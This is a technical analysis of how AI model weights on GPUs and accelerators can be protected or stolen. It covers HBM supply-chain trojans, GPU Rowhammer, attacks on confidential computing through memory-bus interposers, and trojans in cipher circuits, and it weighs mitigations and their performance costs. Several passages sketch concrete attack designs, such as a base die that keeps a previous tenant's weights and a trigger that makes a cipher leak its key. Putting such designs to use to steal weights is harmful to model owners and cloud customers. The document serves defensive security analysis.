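An attacker would replace a memory stack to install one with a trojan, not to steal the data in it, which disappears when the power goes off. After assembly, the attacker would have to detach the original from thousands of microscopic solder joints and attach the new one without damaging the compute die next to it. This is at least as hard as probing, and making the malicious stack also takes a chip design team and access to a memory factory.

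The assumption that nobody could replace a memory stack unnoticed is weaker. The H100's identity key is in the compute die, and its attestation report covers that die's firmware and settings. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that a memory stack has its own key to prove its identity. Comparing serial numbers wouldn't help, because a malicious stack could return the number of the one it replaced, and the GPU would start normally and pass attestation.

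The protection is therefore entirely physical, and it begins only when the package is complete. Until then, the memory stack is shipped and stored as a separate component, so an attacker who can swap it on the way to the packaging plant doesn't have to detach anything.

### Who makes the stack

A memory stack could already contain a trojan when it is sealed in the package, however hard the package is to probe. The sealing would then hide the trojan from inspection just as well as it protects the weights from probes. Gu and colleagues discuss only attackers who open the package, and NVIDIA's remark about everyday tools also concerns attacks on a finished product.

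Several companies handle a memory stack before the package is closed. SK hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the DRAM dies, stacks them on a base die and tests the result. TSMC supplies the base die for SK hynix's HBM4. The finished stack goes to a packaging plant, usually TSMC's for NVIDIA's GPUs, which bonds it to an interposer beside the compute die.

How much extra trust this requires depends on the supplier. TSMC also manufactures NVIDIA's compute dies, and a dishonest insider there could tamper with those directly. Trusting TSMC to make base dies and assemble packages therefore adds more people and steps, but no new company. The memory maker is a new company to trust, and its engineers design the stack, including the circuits that all the data passes through. Memory encryption would remove the need to trust them to keep the model secret.

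Inspection can provide only limited assurance. To examine a die's circuits, an inspector has to remove its layers one at a time, which destroys the die. If an attacker had altered 1% of the stacks in a shipment, an inspector who took apart 50 of them would miss all the altered ones about 60% of the time. If a trojan were in the design itself, every stack would contain it, but each stack would match its official layout, so only someone who understood the purpose of every circuit could find it.

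HBM4's roomier base dies are harder to inspect. Memory makers also offer custom base dies, for which the GPU designer or another customer specifies part of the logic. This can help security, since a GPU company that designs its own base die knows what should be in it and no longer has to rely on the memory maker's design. But a custom die may also include blocks from outside design firms, and each customer's version gets less scrutiny than a standard part used across the industry.

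Custom base dies can also shift the trust boundary. If the designer moves the memory controller from the compute die to the base die, a cipher inside that controller would move with it, and data would cross the interposer unencrypted. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep the cipher on the compute die. If the base die does some of the arithmetic, it needs readable data, so ordinary encryption can't protect the data from it. The designer would then have to treat the base die as a second trusted chip, with its own keys and attestation.

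No case of a malicious circuit in an HBM stack is publicly known, and a supplier caught inserting one would probably lose its largest customers. But such a circuit would be unusually useful to an attacker if the memory were unencrypted. When two customers rent the same GPU one after the other, the firmware erases the memory in between, but it depends on the stack to carry out the erasure. A malicious base die could ignore the command, keep the first customer's weights, and return zeros to anyone who reads those addresses.

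If the second customer is the attacker, their program can then write a secret trigger value to memory. The base die recognizes the value and starts returning the old weights. To answer reads correctly until then, the base die would need a record of which data it should have erased. At one bit for every 32 bytes, this record would take up about 0.4% of the stack. The attacker wouldn't have to open the package or break through a firewall, because the GPU would treat the stolen weights as the attacker's own data.

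Nobody has built such a circuit, and the attacker would also have to be assigned the same GPU as the victim. The attack also depends on the memory being unencrypted. If the compute die encrypted memory with a new key for each customer, the trigger would reach the stack as random-looking bits, and the old weights would decrypt to noise.

### Flipping bits from software

Sealing the package also does not prevent Rowhammer, an attack in which a program uses the GPU's own memory controller to disturb the DRAM. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 on the circuit board.

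To flip a bit, a program has to open nearby rows of memory thousands of times before the DRAM's next refresh restores the charge in its cells. NVIDIA doesn't reveal which addresses share a memory bank, so Lin and colleagues timed pairs of reads. Two rows in the same bank take longer to read because the bank has to close one before it can open the other. A single thread was too slow, with about 100,000 openings per refresh period, so they ran many threads in parallel and got close to the maximum of about 500,000. The memory also has a defense that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbors, but it could track only 16 rows per bank, and patterns with 17 or more got past it.

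They found eight bit flips in the four banks they tested. An attacker can use them only if the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU. The attacker releases a block of memory that contains a vulnerable cell, and the memory manager gives the block to the victim's program, which loads its weights there. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical 16-bit weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such flip cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80% to less than 0.1%, and four other classifiers failed almost as completely. Flips in less important bits had practically no effect.

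Lin and colleagues had turned off the card's error-correcting code, which would have repaired these single flips. NVIDIA recommended enabling it, but that is no longer enough. *GPUThor*, by largely the same team, opens the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that distract the built-in defense. On the same model of card, this raised the number of flips per bank from 2 to more than 14,000. With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. The team also found three flips close enough together that the code miscorrected them without raising an alarm. They used such flips to alter the GPU's page tables and gain full control of the host computer.

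These results are for GDDR6. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, which has HBM2e, and the GPUThor team found none on an A30 with HBM2. Neither team reports testing a GPU with HBM3, which the H100 uses.

Repeatedly opening a row of HBM2 memory can flip bits. Olgun and Osseiran (2023) showed this in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* by testing six chips mounted on boards without a GPU. How easily bits flipped varied widely between chips, and even between channels of the same chip. At least one chip had an undocumented defense that tracked frequently opened rows. Lin and colleagues report that flipping a bit took around 20,000 row openings in earlier HBM2 tests, compared with 12,300 for the weakest cell they found on the A6000.

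Researchers have shown in the laboratory that HBM is vulnerable to bit flips, but apparently not yet in a working GPU. The failed attempts on GPUs are weak evidence of safety, because newer HBM has error correction inside the memory chips that repairs single flips before any program can detect them. GPUThor also suggests that more sophisticated attack patterns might work where the ones it tested failed.

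Confidential mode blocks the attack on a neighbor's model because it gives each GPU to a single virtual machine, so no other customer's data shares its memory banks. Lin and colleagues left other attacks on GPUs in this mode for future work. The GPUThor team lists integrity checks on DRAM among the possible defenses, since they detect a changed bit no matter how the attacker flipped it. NVIDIA hasn't documented a cryptographic integrity check for the HBM in any of its GPUs.

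## What must still be trusted: the compute die, its keys and its firmware

Encrypted memory protects a model only if the compute die is trustworthy. The die holds the keys, computes with the unencrypted weights and signs the statements a remote user relies on when deciding whether to send those weights. GuardNN, by Hua and colleagues, explicitly assumes that a trusted manufacturer designs and makes the accelerator, embeds a private key in each chip and issues a certificate for it. This assumption can fail at several points, from the chip's manufacture to its final output.

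### From device key to signed result

The chip signs messages with the private key it holds, called the device key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but not produce them. The manufacturer signs the certificate to confirm that this public key belongs to a genuine chip, so a user only has to know the manufacturer's public key beforehand.

A session begins when the host computer sends the instruction GetPK, and the chip returns its public key and certificate. InitSession then runs a Diffie-Hellman key exchange on an elliptic curve. Both sides know a public point G on the curve. The user picks a secret number a and sends the product aG. The chip picks b and sends bG, signed with its device key. Each side multiplies what it received by its own number:

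a × (bG) = b × (aG) = abG

Both derive the session key from this shared value. Someone who records aG and bG can't compute abG, because nobody knows a practical way to get a from aG. A malicious host can't replace bG with its own value, because it can't sign the replacement.

The user encrypts the weights and the input with the session key. SetWeight and SetInput decrypt them and re-encrypt them for DRAM with the memory key, which the chip creates at the start of the session and keeps on the die. ExportOutput reads the output from DRAM and encrypts it with the session key. SignOutput signs hashes of the input, weights, output and instructions with the device key, so the user can check which chip produced the output and how.

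| Stage | Secret at stake | Who could cheat | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Device key | Someone who handles the key before it goes into the chip | The ability to impersonate that chip |
| Certification | The manufacturer's signing key | Someone with access to that key | Certificates for any number of chips that don't exist |
| Key exchange | The chip's random number b | Someone who rigged the random number generator | The session key, from a recording of the exchange |
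| Computation | Memory key | Someone who altered the cipher circuit | The readable weights and activations of that session |
| Signing | Device key | Someone with a copy of it | A valid signature on a false answer |

An attacker with a copied device key can impersonate an accelerator using a program on an ordinary computer, which presents the certificate, signs its half of the key exchange and receives the weights. The user's checks all succeed because the key is genuine. The key can come from any chip, unless the user accepts only certain ones. A company that owns its accelerators could keep a list of their public keys and refuse all others, but someone renting from a cloud provider usually takes whatever chip is free.

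The two sides choose new values of a and b for every session, so someone who steals the device key can't decrypt sessions recorded before the theft.

A rigged random number generator is harder to notice than a stolen key. Suppose its numbers all come from a set of only 2³², about 4.3 billion. Statistical tests would not detect this, but an attacker who knows the set could try each number as b until bG matches the recorded value, which would take an ordinary computer hours.

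The user must also trust GuardNN's firmware, about 4,500 lines of code that a small processor on the chip runs to carry out the new instructions. The hashes that the chip signs cover the user's data and the instruction sequence but not this firmware, so the user relies on the manufacturer to install the right version. Hua and colleagues built the prototype on a reprogrammable chip from AMD Xilinx, whose chips didn't support remote attestation of the circuit loaded into them, so the prototype couldn't have proved its own design to a user. They describe it mainly as a functional demonstration.

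### How GuardNN manages without a trusted host

Hua and colleagues secure an accelerator and its host by restricting what the host can instruct the accelerator to do. This avoids the more obvious approach of running the scheduling software in an enclave on the host's processor and trusting the processor, the accelerator and the link between them. Scheduling software for neural networks is large and complex, but it produces few kinds of instruction. Google's first TPU has about a dozen, five of which are important.

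GuardNN extends the accelerator's instruction set, and none of its instructions outputs unencrypted data. Even if the host runs layers in the wrong order, skips them or gives them the wrong addresses, the output is still encrypted, either for DRAM or for the remote user. An enclave on an ordinary processor can't guarantee this, because its program can output anything. An attacker who altered the program could make it output the secrets, so the processor has to protect integrity even if the user cares only about secrecy.

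A user who also wants correct results turns on integrity protection and checks the signed hash of the instructions. To check it, the user needs to know which instructions the host should have sent, and can get that list by compiling the network on their own computer. This means trusting some complex software again, though on a machine the user controls.

The guarantee also depends on a single user owning both the model and the input, as Hua and colleagues assume. When a company sells access to its model, the inputs belong to its customers, and the company can read them if it holds the session key. If GuardNN were extended so that the company supplied the weights and a customer held the key for inputs and outputs, a customer working with a dishonest host could extract the model. The customer would send an input containing a single 1 among zeros. The host would feed it straight into, for example,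 layer 40 and export the result, which is one column of that layer's weight matrix. If the matrix had 8,192 columns, 8,192 such requests would reveal all the weights in that matrix. To prevent this, the chip would have to enforce the right instruction sequence before releasing an output, so secrecy would again depend on integrity.

The trusted part is small because it excludes the host. The prototype has 21,800 lines of code: 9,000 for the original accelerator, 8,300 for the protection and the rest for the firmware. Hua and colleagues estimate that a processor enclave has millions of lines of trusted code. Less code leaves less room for bugs, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer.

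### Why NVIDIA's mode also needs a trusted processor

NVIDIA's GPUs run customers' own programs, so NVIDIA can't limit them to a dozen safe instructions. Their confidential-computing mode instead depends on the confidential virtual machine on the host's processor. Gu and colleagues point out that this virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection too.

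Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the purpose of secure enclaves as separating who runs a chip, who secures it and who controls the data. In a rented GPU server, a cloud provider runs the chips, the CPU maker and NVIDIA secure them, and the customer controls the data. The customer has to trust both companies, along with the operating system and drivers inside the virtual machine.

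The GPU's identity starts with a device key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on the die. Software in the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the driver's, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

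The GPU signs its attestation report with a separate attestation key, derived from a secret in the fuses and hashes of its firmware, rather than with the device key itself. The customer's software compares the hashes in the report with a reference list downloaded from NVIDIA. An insider who could sign malicious firmware would get the GPU to start it, but the hashes would differ from the list unless the insider also obtained NVIDIA's signature on a false one. Both signatures come from NVIDIA, so the check helps more against one dishonest employee than against the company itself or a government that can compel it.

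Before that, each security processor in the GPU verifies the signature on the next one's firmware. On some boards, the chain starts outside the GPU with a controller from the chipmaker Microchip, so that company must be trusted too. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, note that these signatures show who approved the firmware but not whether it is free of vulnerabilities. The customer therefore also has to check that the version is current.

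### Stealing the processor's keys from its memory

In 2025, researchers showed that a GPU's confidential mode can fail because of the processor beside it. Three attacks used an interposer on the memory bus.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
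| Cost | Up to $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| Technology attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX protects single programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA's mode requires the latter. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the range of costs for the two DDR4 attacks. Keysight makes measuring instruments, and according to CyberInsider, the TEE.fail team built its recorder partly from secondhand Keysight components.

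WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the deterministic encryption of server memory. Intel describes the method as building a dictionary that maps ciphertext to plaintext for data with few possible values. For example, suppose a signing program processes a 256-bit secret four bits at a time and writes each piece to the same address. Only 16 values can appear there, so an attacker who has learned their ciphertexts can read the secret in 64 steps without breaking the cipher.

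WireTap extracted the key that signs SGX attestations, and TEE.fail also extracted keys from newer technologies. Chuang and colleagues, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say these include AMD's SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding. Ciphertext Hiding stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop a device from recording traffic on the wires.

SecurityWeek reports that attackers can use the stolen attestation keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. The attack doesn't require the GPU's device key, which stays safe in its own die. A dishonest operator starts an ordinary virtual machine, forges a processor report that describes it as confidential, and attaches a genuine GPU, which produces a genuine report. In the key exchange that Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU proves its identity to the driver, but the driver does not prove that it runs in a confidential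 virtual machine. Both reports pass the customer's checks, so the customer sends the weights. The operator can then read them in the virtual machine's memory before the driver encrypts them for the GPU.

AMD and Intel treat physical attacks as out of scope and haven't offered a fix for TEE.fail. After Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a memory-encryption feature in some Xeon processors that can give additional protection, as SecurityWeek reported, and urged customers to guard their machines. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can repair the flaw, and they published everything needed to build the attack board. Intel and AMD did answer BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same group, with software fixes, according to KU Leuven.

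Guarding the building is reasonable advice for a company that owns its servers, but a cloud customer can't follow it because the provider controls the building. Customers also pay for confidential computing mainly to avoid having to trust the provider.

GuardNN would resist these attacks. Its version numbers prevent repeated ciphertexts, and the code that handles the keys fits into 256 kilobytes of memory next to the small processor, so it never uses DRAM. But Hua and colleagues leave out power and electromagnetic leakage. This leakage threatens the device key more than the weights, because one small processor computes each signature by working through a secret in a fixed order. Signing takes 4.8 milliseconds in the prototype, so a dishonest host can request signatures continuously and measure about 750,000 per hour. A commercial version would need signing code that resists such measurements.

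### What the study of NVIDIA's mode found closed or unprotected

Much of the GPU's own security system is hidden from outside, unlike the dependence on a processor. For their 2026 study, Gu and colleagues could read the public source code of two NVIDIA drivers, but the firmware inside the GPU is closed, and so are the parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, that prepare a customer's computations. They had to infer what happens in these closed parts by recording inputs and outputs and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents.

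In a talk, NVIDIA's engineers said that one of the GPU's security processors switches on confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but according to the patents, a second processor does both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless because the customer has to trust both processors. They also could not determine how NVIDIA installs and updates the second processor's firmware.

They identified 44 session keys and six paths on which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found no protection missing from the bulk data they could follow, but most of the weak points were in the bookkeeping around it:

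| Path | What stays unencrypted or observable | Possible use to a hostile host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths | Identifying commands, and perhaps reordering, repeating or dropping them |
| Memory transfers by that processor | How long transfers take | Estimating their size |
| Reports of memory faults | A counter of new faults | Little, because faults are rare |
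| Shared memory management | The queue that sets up the secure channels | Redirecting the queue, though the GPU rejects commands without a valid signature |
| Erasing memory | The erase commands and the signals that report completion | Observing erasures and faking the signals |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The exposed queues are easy to find. A table in shared memory lists the addresses of all the queue entries, and its first line contains the table's own address. An attacker can therefore search memory for a page that begins with its own address, which takes at most 17 million comparisons in the test machine's 64 gigabytes. Message lengths then help the attacker identify individual commands, since few types of command need more than one queue entry.

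The completion signals are unprotected because the security processor that erases memory can decrypt data but not encrypt it. A host that fakes the signal could cause the driver to treat an unfinished erasure as complete. The consequences are probably limited, because the GPU wipes its memory again when it resets between customers.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues wrote that redirecting the queue for memory management could only halt the computation, which the threat model excludes. In the 2026 version, they wrote that it partly undermines the integrity of execution. Neither version describes a working attack that extracts weights.

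Gu and colleagues don't mention a reply from NVIDIA to their findings, but the company has since given the erase commands separate keys in newer drivers. These include an encryption key that the driver doesn't use yet, which the researchers suspect is meant for the commands that are still readable. For the CUDA path, which carries the model, customers can rely only on NVIDIA's assurances.

### A trojan in the cipher circuit

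Even if the firmware were open and flawless, the circuits could still be malicious. A trojan in the cipher is especially dangerous because the key is so small. Das, Hasler and colleagues at Germany's Barkhausen Institut built one into a real 22-nanometer chip made by GlobalFoundries (*Attack on Memory Encryption in MPSoCs using HT-infected AES core*).

The chip measures 11.24 square millimeters and has 12 sections, four of which contain processors. A guard circuit at the edge of each section blocks any communication that the operating system hasn't approved. The guard doesn't stop the trojan, because the trojan responds to data that a program submits for encryption, and submitting data is a permitted request. The trojan activates when certain bits of that data coincide with the state of its internal counters, and it then outputs the tenth AES round key instead of the ciphertext. The attacker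 runs the key schedule backward from that round key to recover the secret key, then decrypts whatever the chip has stored in DRAM.

The trojan increased the area of the AES circuit by 0.11%, or about 100 square micrometers, and its power consumption by 0.07%. Das and colleagues conclude that nobody would notice such small differences. They report area and power but no measured key leak from the finished chip, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the trojan fits than that the attack works.

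It may also be easier to find than its size suggests. For one choice of settings, the paper gives the rarest part of the trigger a probability of 2.34 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 43 million. If that applies to each encryption, a circuit running at 100 megahertz and taking 22 cycles per block would encrypt 43 million blocks of random data in about ten seconds. A factory test that ran for a few minutes and compared every output with that of a correct copy of AES would probably catch it. An attacker could avoid this by making the trigger depend on more bits, which would make the circuit slightly larger.

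Das and colleagues assume that the data itself goes through AES. In counter mode it doesn't, but the attack needs only small changes. The trigger would have to respond to addresses and versions, which GuardNN's untrusted host can influence by choosing where tensors lie and how many inputs to submit. When the trojan fires, the round key takes the place of the pad, and the block that leaves the chip is:

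ciphertext = data ⊕ tenth round key

If the data is zero, as activations often are, the round key itself appears on the memory bus. The attacker doesn't need to know which block contains it, because an ordinary computer could test all 8.75 billion 16-byte blocks in a 140-gigabyte recording as round keys in well under a day. The authentication tag would not detect this, since the chip computes it for whatever ciphertext it produces.

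This also makes a memory trojan more useful to an attacker. A circuit in an HBM base die can't extract anything from ciphertext alone, but it could store the one block that reveals the key. GuardNN uses a new memory key for each session, which limits what a single leak exposes, but the trojan can trigger again in the next session.

### A trojan among the multipliers

The circuits that multiply weights and activations need both unencrypted, so a trojan there can read the weights without breaking any encryption. Getting them off the chip is the difficult part, because the chip encrypts everything the trojan writes to DRAM and uses the session key to encrypt everything sent to the user.

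A malicious circuit on the die could leak data through timing, for example by slightly delaying some memory requests. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 35 years, but leaking a 128-bit memory key would take about an eighth of a second. An attacker could then use the key to decrypt a recording of the encrypted weights. A designer who can't inspect the whole die should therefore worry first about circuits that can reach a key, and minimize the wiring between those circuits and the multipliers.

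An attacker who is a customer can also extract the weights through the chip's answers, which reach customers in readable form. If a service returns 1,000 scores per request and the trojan hides four bits of the weights in the least significant digits of each score, the attacker needs 280 million requests to extract the whole model. A service that returns only text leaks much less per request. Rounding the scores would remove most of this channel.

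A trojan on the compute die could change answers more easily than it could steal weights. If it altered a few weights on the die, as the one built by Warnecke and colleagues does, GuardNN's signature would still be valid for the wrong result. The chip hashes the weights when it imports them and the output when it exports it, but it has no independent record of the arithmetic in between. The user could repeat some requests on a different make of accelerator and compare the answers. This would expose frequent errors, but probably not a trojan that activates only for one specific image.

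### Reducing the trust in the manufacturer

Several remedies address parts of the problem, and each leaves a different party in a position to cheat.

If the factory generates device keys and writes them into chips, someone there can keep copies. The chip can instead generate its own key pair and reveal only the public key. One way is to derive the private key from tiny manufacturing differences. When the power comes on, many memory cells on a die settle at 0 or 1 in a pattern that differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same for each chip. Error correction removes the small variations, and the chip turns the pattern into the same key every time it starts. No fuses store the key, so a thief can't read it from an unpowered chip under a microscope.

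Even with this, somebody at the factory still has to certify that a given public key came from a genuine chip. Anyone who can add an extra public key to the list can make a nonexistent chip appear genuine. A public log of all certificates would let the manufacturer's auditors compare the number of certificates with the number of chips sold. This also doesn't stop a circuit from leaking the key, since such a circuit works no matter how the chip obtained the key.

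Open roots of trust address the complaint of Gu and colleagues. A root of trust is the small block that starts first, holds the device key and checks the rest of the firmware. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for such blocks. NVIDIA founded Caliptra with AMD, Google and Microsoft. Outsiders can search the published circuit design and firmware for errors and backdoors, but they can't tell from those files whether the factory built the same circuit. The rest of the accelerator, including the memory cipher, usually stays proprietary.

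Split manufacturing is meant to protect against a dishonest factory. One company makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and another adds the upper wiring, so the first doesn't know the complete circuit and has trouble finding targets such as the wires that carry a key. But layout software places connected parts close together, which lets an attacker guess many of the missing connections. The second factory also has to match the precision of the first, which is a serious obstacle for the most advanced chips. Split manufacturing doesn't stop a dishonest designer or supplier of circuit blocks, who can put a trojan in the design before manufacturing begins.

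Inspection can reveal a change made at the factory if the inspector has the correct layout. The compute die of an H100 measures 814 square millimeters. At a resolution of 10 nanometers, an image of one layer has about 8 trillion pixels, and a microscope that records 10 million per second would need more than nine days for each of the die's many layers. Checking only the blocks that handle keys would be far quicker. GuardNN suits this approach because its security functions are small and separate from the multipliers. Inspection destroys the die, so the owner has to assume that the others from the same batch are alike.

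A designer can also make the cipher tolerate one dishonest supplier. Two AES circuits from different companies, with independent keys, would each produce a pad, and the chip would XOR both pads with the data. If one circuit outputs its round key instead of a pad, the other circuit's pad still hides that key. An attacker would need trojans in both circuits. The chip would do twice as many AES operations, and the designer would have to ensure that neither circuit can access the other's key. This method can't protect the multipliers, because they can't work on encrypted data.

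## What memory protection costs in speed, area and energy

The authentication tags and stored version numbers used to protect memory add traffic between the memory and the compute die, and the cipher takes up area and uses power on the die. Encryption alone adds no traffic, because ciphertext is as long as the original data. But the cipher has to process data as fast as the memory transfers it, or the multipliers will stall.

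### Why memory speed limits text generation

An H100 running a language model with 8 billion two-byte weights for a single user has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights to produce one token. Its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes about 4.8 milliseconds. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 16 billion operations per token. The H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds, and the multipliers are idle more than 99% of the time.

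In this situation, computation cannot hide the delay from extra memory traffic. If tags add 12.5% to the traffic, as 8-byte tags on 64-byte blocks do, each token takes 12.5% longer and output drops from 209 to 186 tokens per second.

A server that produces the next token for 100 conversations at once reads each weight once and uses it 100 times. Reading the weights still takes three times as long as the arithmetic, and the two take equal time only at about 300 conversations. A mixture-of-experts model that picks 8 of 256 experts for each token needs much larger batches to reach that point, because each expert receives on average only one token in 32.

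Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, since every conversation has its own. In a model with 80 layers, 140 gigabytes of weights and 328 kilobytes of cache per token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens has a cache of 3.3 gigabytes. With 43 such conversations in a batch, the accelerator reads about as much cache as weights at every step.

Prompts are different because the model can process all their tokens together. For a prompt of 3,000 tokens, the H100 needs at least 48 milliseconds for the arithmetic but less than 5 to read the 8 billion weights. Another 0.6 milliseconds of memory traffic adds no delay because it overlaps with the arithmetic. Training also processes thousands of tokens at a time and can hide extra traffic this way, except when it updates the weights, which takes too few operations per weight to cover the traffic.

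### What the simulations found

The MgX, GuardNN and SeDA papers all compare their designs with a general-purpose scheme like that of the original SGX, which works on 64-byte blocks and needs an integrity tree.

To evaluate MgX, Hua and colleagues simulated four image classifiers running on CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from Xilinx, with two channels of DDR3 memory that together move about 21 gigabytes per second. The general-purpose scheme increased memory traffic by 29% and running time by 15%. MgX, with one tag per kilobyte, increased traffic by 0.8% and running time by less than 1%. In simulated training, the general-purpose scheme increased running time by 24%, and MgX by less than 1%. The paper's introduction gives the general-purpose scheme's overhead as 20% to 30%, somewhat higher than the paper's own measurements of running time.

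Extending the general-purpose scheme from 128 megabytes to 8 gigabytes of protected memory adds two levels to its tree, but it changed the running time by less than 0.2%. A neural network reads memory mostly in order, so a small on-chip cache can hold the upper levels of the tree. Most of the overhead comes from each block's version and tag.

CHaiDNN is a lenient test, however, because arithmetic limits its speed more than memory does. Doubling the number of memory channels from two to four shortened the running time of the classifier ResNet-50 by only 10%. Much of the extra traffic could therefore overlap with arithmetic, which it couldn't do in text generation. With a single channel, where memory was the bottleneck, the general-purpose scheme did significantly worse, while MgX's overhead stayed close to zero. The training result is weaker evidence because CHaiDNN can't train networks. Hua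 and colleagues approximated the backward pass with inference steps and left out the weight updates, the part of training where extra traffic is hardest to overlap with arithmetic.

GuardNN's prototype shows the overhead of encryption alone. Hua and colleagues built it on a reprogrammable chip, again starting from CHaiDNN, and used encryption without tags, which avoided extra traffic. It was still up to 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator, mainly because its three AES engines had slightly less throughput than the memory. A fourth engine would have reduced the largest slowdown to 1.9%. Each engine increased the accelerator's use of lookup tables, the chip's basic logic units, by 8.2%, so three added about a quarter. The increase is this large partly because the chip runs at only 200 megahertz, far below the speed of the memory bus.

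At startup, the prototype also took 23 milliseconds to exchange keys and 43 milliseconds to import the weights of VGG-16, the largest of the networks. VGG-16 has 138 million weights of one byte each, so the prototype imported about 3.2 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a language model with 140 gigabytes of weights would take 44 seconds to load.

For larger networks, Hua and colleagues simulated a chip like Google's first TPU. The general-purpose scheme increased traffic by 35%. Inference took 1.25 times as long as it did without protection, and training took 1.29 times as long. GuardNN with encryption and tags increased traffic by 2.4%. The paper's text gives GuardNN's average inference overhead as 1.05%, but a table lists 1.05 times for VGG-16, which would be 5%.

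GuardNN's simulated overhead is probably about 5%, a fifth of the general-purpose scheme's, rather than the 1.05% printed in the text. Elsewhere, the paper describes the VGG-16 result as "only 5% overhead". The text also gives 1.04% for encryption without tags, which would mean that tags add only 0.01 percentage points of overhead, although they add 2.4% to the traffic. The percent signs are probably a mistake, and the figures should read 1.04 and 1.05 times the baseline. Encryption would then add 4% and tags one more percentage point, which is far more plausible.

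*SeDA* simulated 13 networks on a similar server chip with 20 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and on a phone chip with 10 gigabytes per second. On the server chip, the general-purpose scheme ran 22% slower than the same chip without protection. MgX ran 11% slower with 64-byte blocks and 4% slower with 512-byte blocks, while SeDA ran less than 1% slower. MgX's own paper reports a smaller slowdown for MgX, mainly because its tags each cover a kilobyte.

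SeDA's main result is a 12.26% reduction in overhead on the server chip and 12.29% on the phone chip, but the paper doesn't give the baseline. The figures fit a comparison with MgX using 64-byte blocks. On the server chip, MgX runs at 0.891 times the unprotected speed, and raising that to almost 1 is a 12.3% increase. SeDA saves about 11 percentage points of the unprotected speed. It would be only about 4.5% faster than MgX with 512-byte blocks.

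The next table gives all the inference results as extra running time, with SeDA's slowdowns converted accordingly.

| Simulation | Memory speed | Scheme | Extra traffic | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MgX | 21 GB/s | General-purpose | 29% | 15% |
| MgX | 21 GB/s | MgX, 1-kilobyte blocks | 0.8% | Under 1% |
| GuardNN | 34 GB/s on the original TPU | General-purpose | 35% | 25% |
| GuardNN | 34 GB/s on the original TPU | GuardNN with tags | 2.4% | Probably 5% |
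| SeDA, server chip | 20 GB/s | General-purpose | 30% | 28% |
| SeDA, server chip | 20 GB/s | MgX, 64-byte blocks | 12.5% | 12% |
| SeDA, server chip | 20 GB/s | MgX, 512-byte blocks | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| SeDA, server chip | 20 GB/s | SeDA, one tag per layer | 0.1% | Under 1% |

With 64-byte blocks, running time on SeDA's simulated chip rose by almost the same percentage as memory traffic, as it would for a language model generating text. With 512-byte blocks, running time rose by only half the percentage that traffic did, and the paper doesn't explain why.

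Extra traffic also takes energy. In their 2026 extension of SeDA, Xuan and colleagues calculated that the general-purpose scheme increased memory access energy by about 30%, MgX with 64-byte blocks by about 13%, and their own design by less than 1.6%. They call this an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency. That figure seems to be the share of the extra energy that their design avoids on the phone chip, where the increase falls from 12.9% to 1.6%. Total memory access energy falls by only about 10%.

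SeDA saves time by using layer-wide tags, so it would still save time without the shortcut that exposes the AES key. It would lose its savings in area, however, because a safe design needs more engines as memory gets faster, whereas Xuan and colleagues report that the area of their cipher stays nearly constant regardless of memory speed.

### From 20 gigabytes per second to 22 terabytes

An H100's memory is 168 times as fast as that of SeDA's server chip. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, with HBM4, moves about 22 terabytes per second, or 1,100 times as much as SeDA's chip. Memory speed affects the number of AES engines needed but not the percentage of extra traffic.

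The fastest engine that Xuan and colleagues list produces 16 bytes of pad per cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz, that is 24 gigabytes per second. The two GPUs would therefore need:

3,350 ÷ 24 ≈ 140 engines for the H100

22,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 920 engines for Rubin

Each engine has 78,800 gates, so the totals are about 11 million and 72 million gates. A gate here counts as four transistors, so even 72 million gates amount to about 0.4% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Rubin has several times as many transistors as the H100.

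Power is a bigger concern. The engine uses 165 picojoules for each 16-byte block. At full memory speed, the H100 reads 209 billion blocks per second, so its engines would use 35 watts. Rubin's would use 227 watts. A slower clock would require more engines but would not increase the total power, which depends on the number of blocks processed per second.

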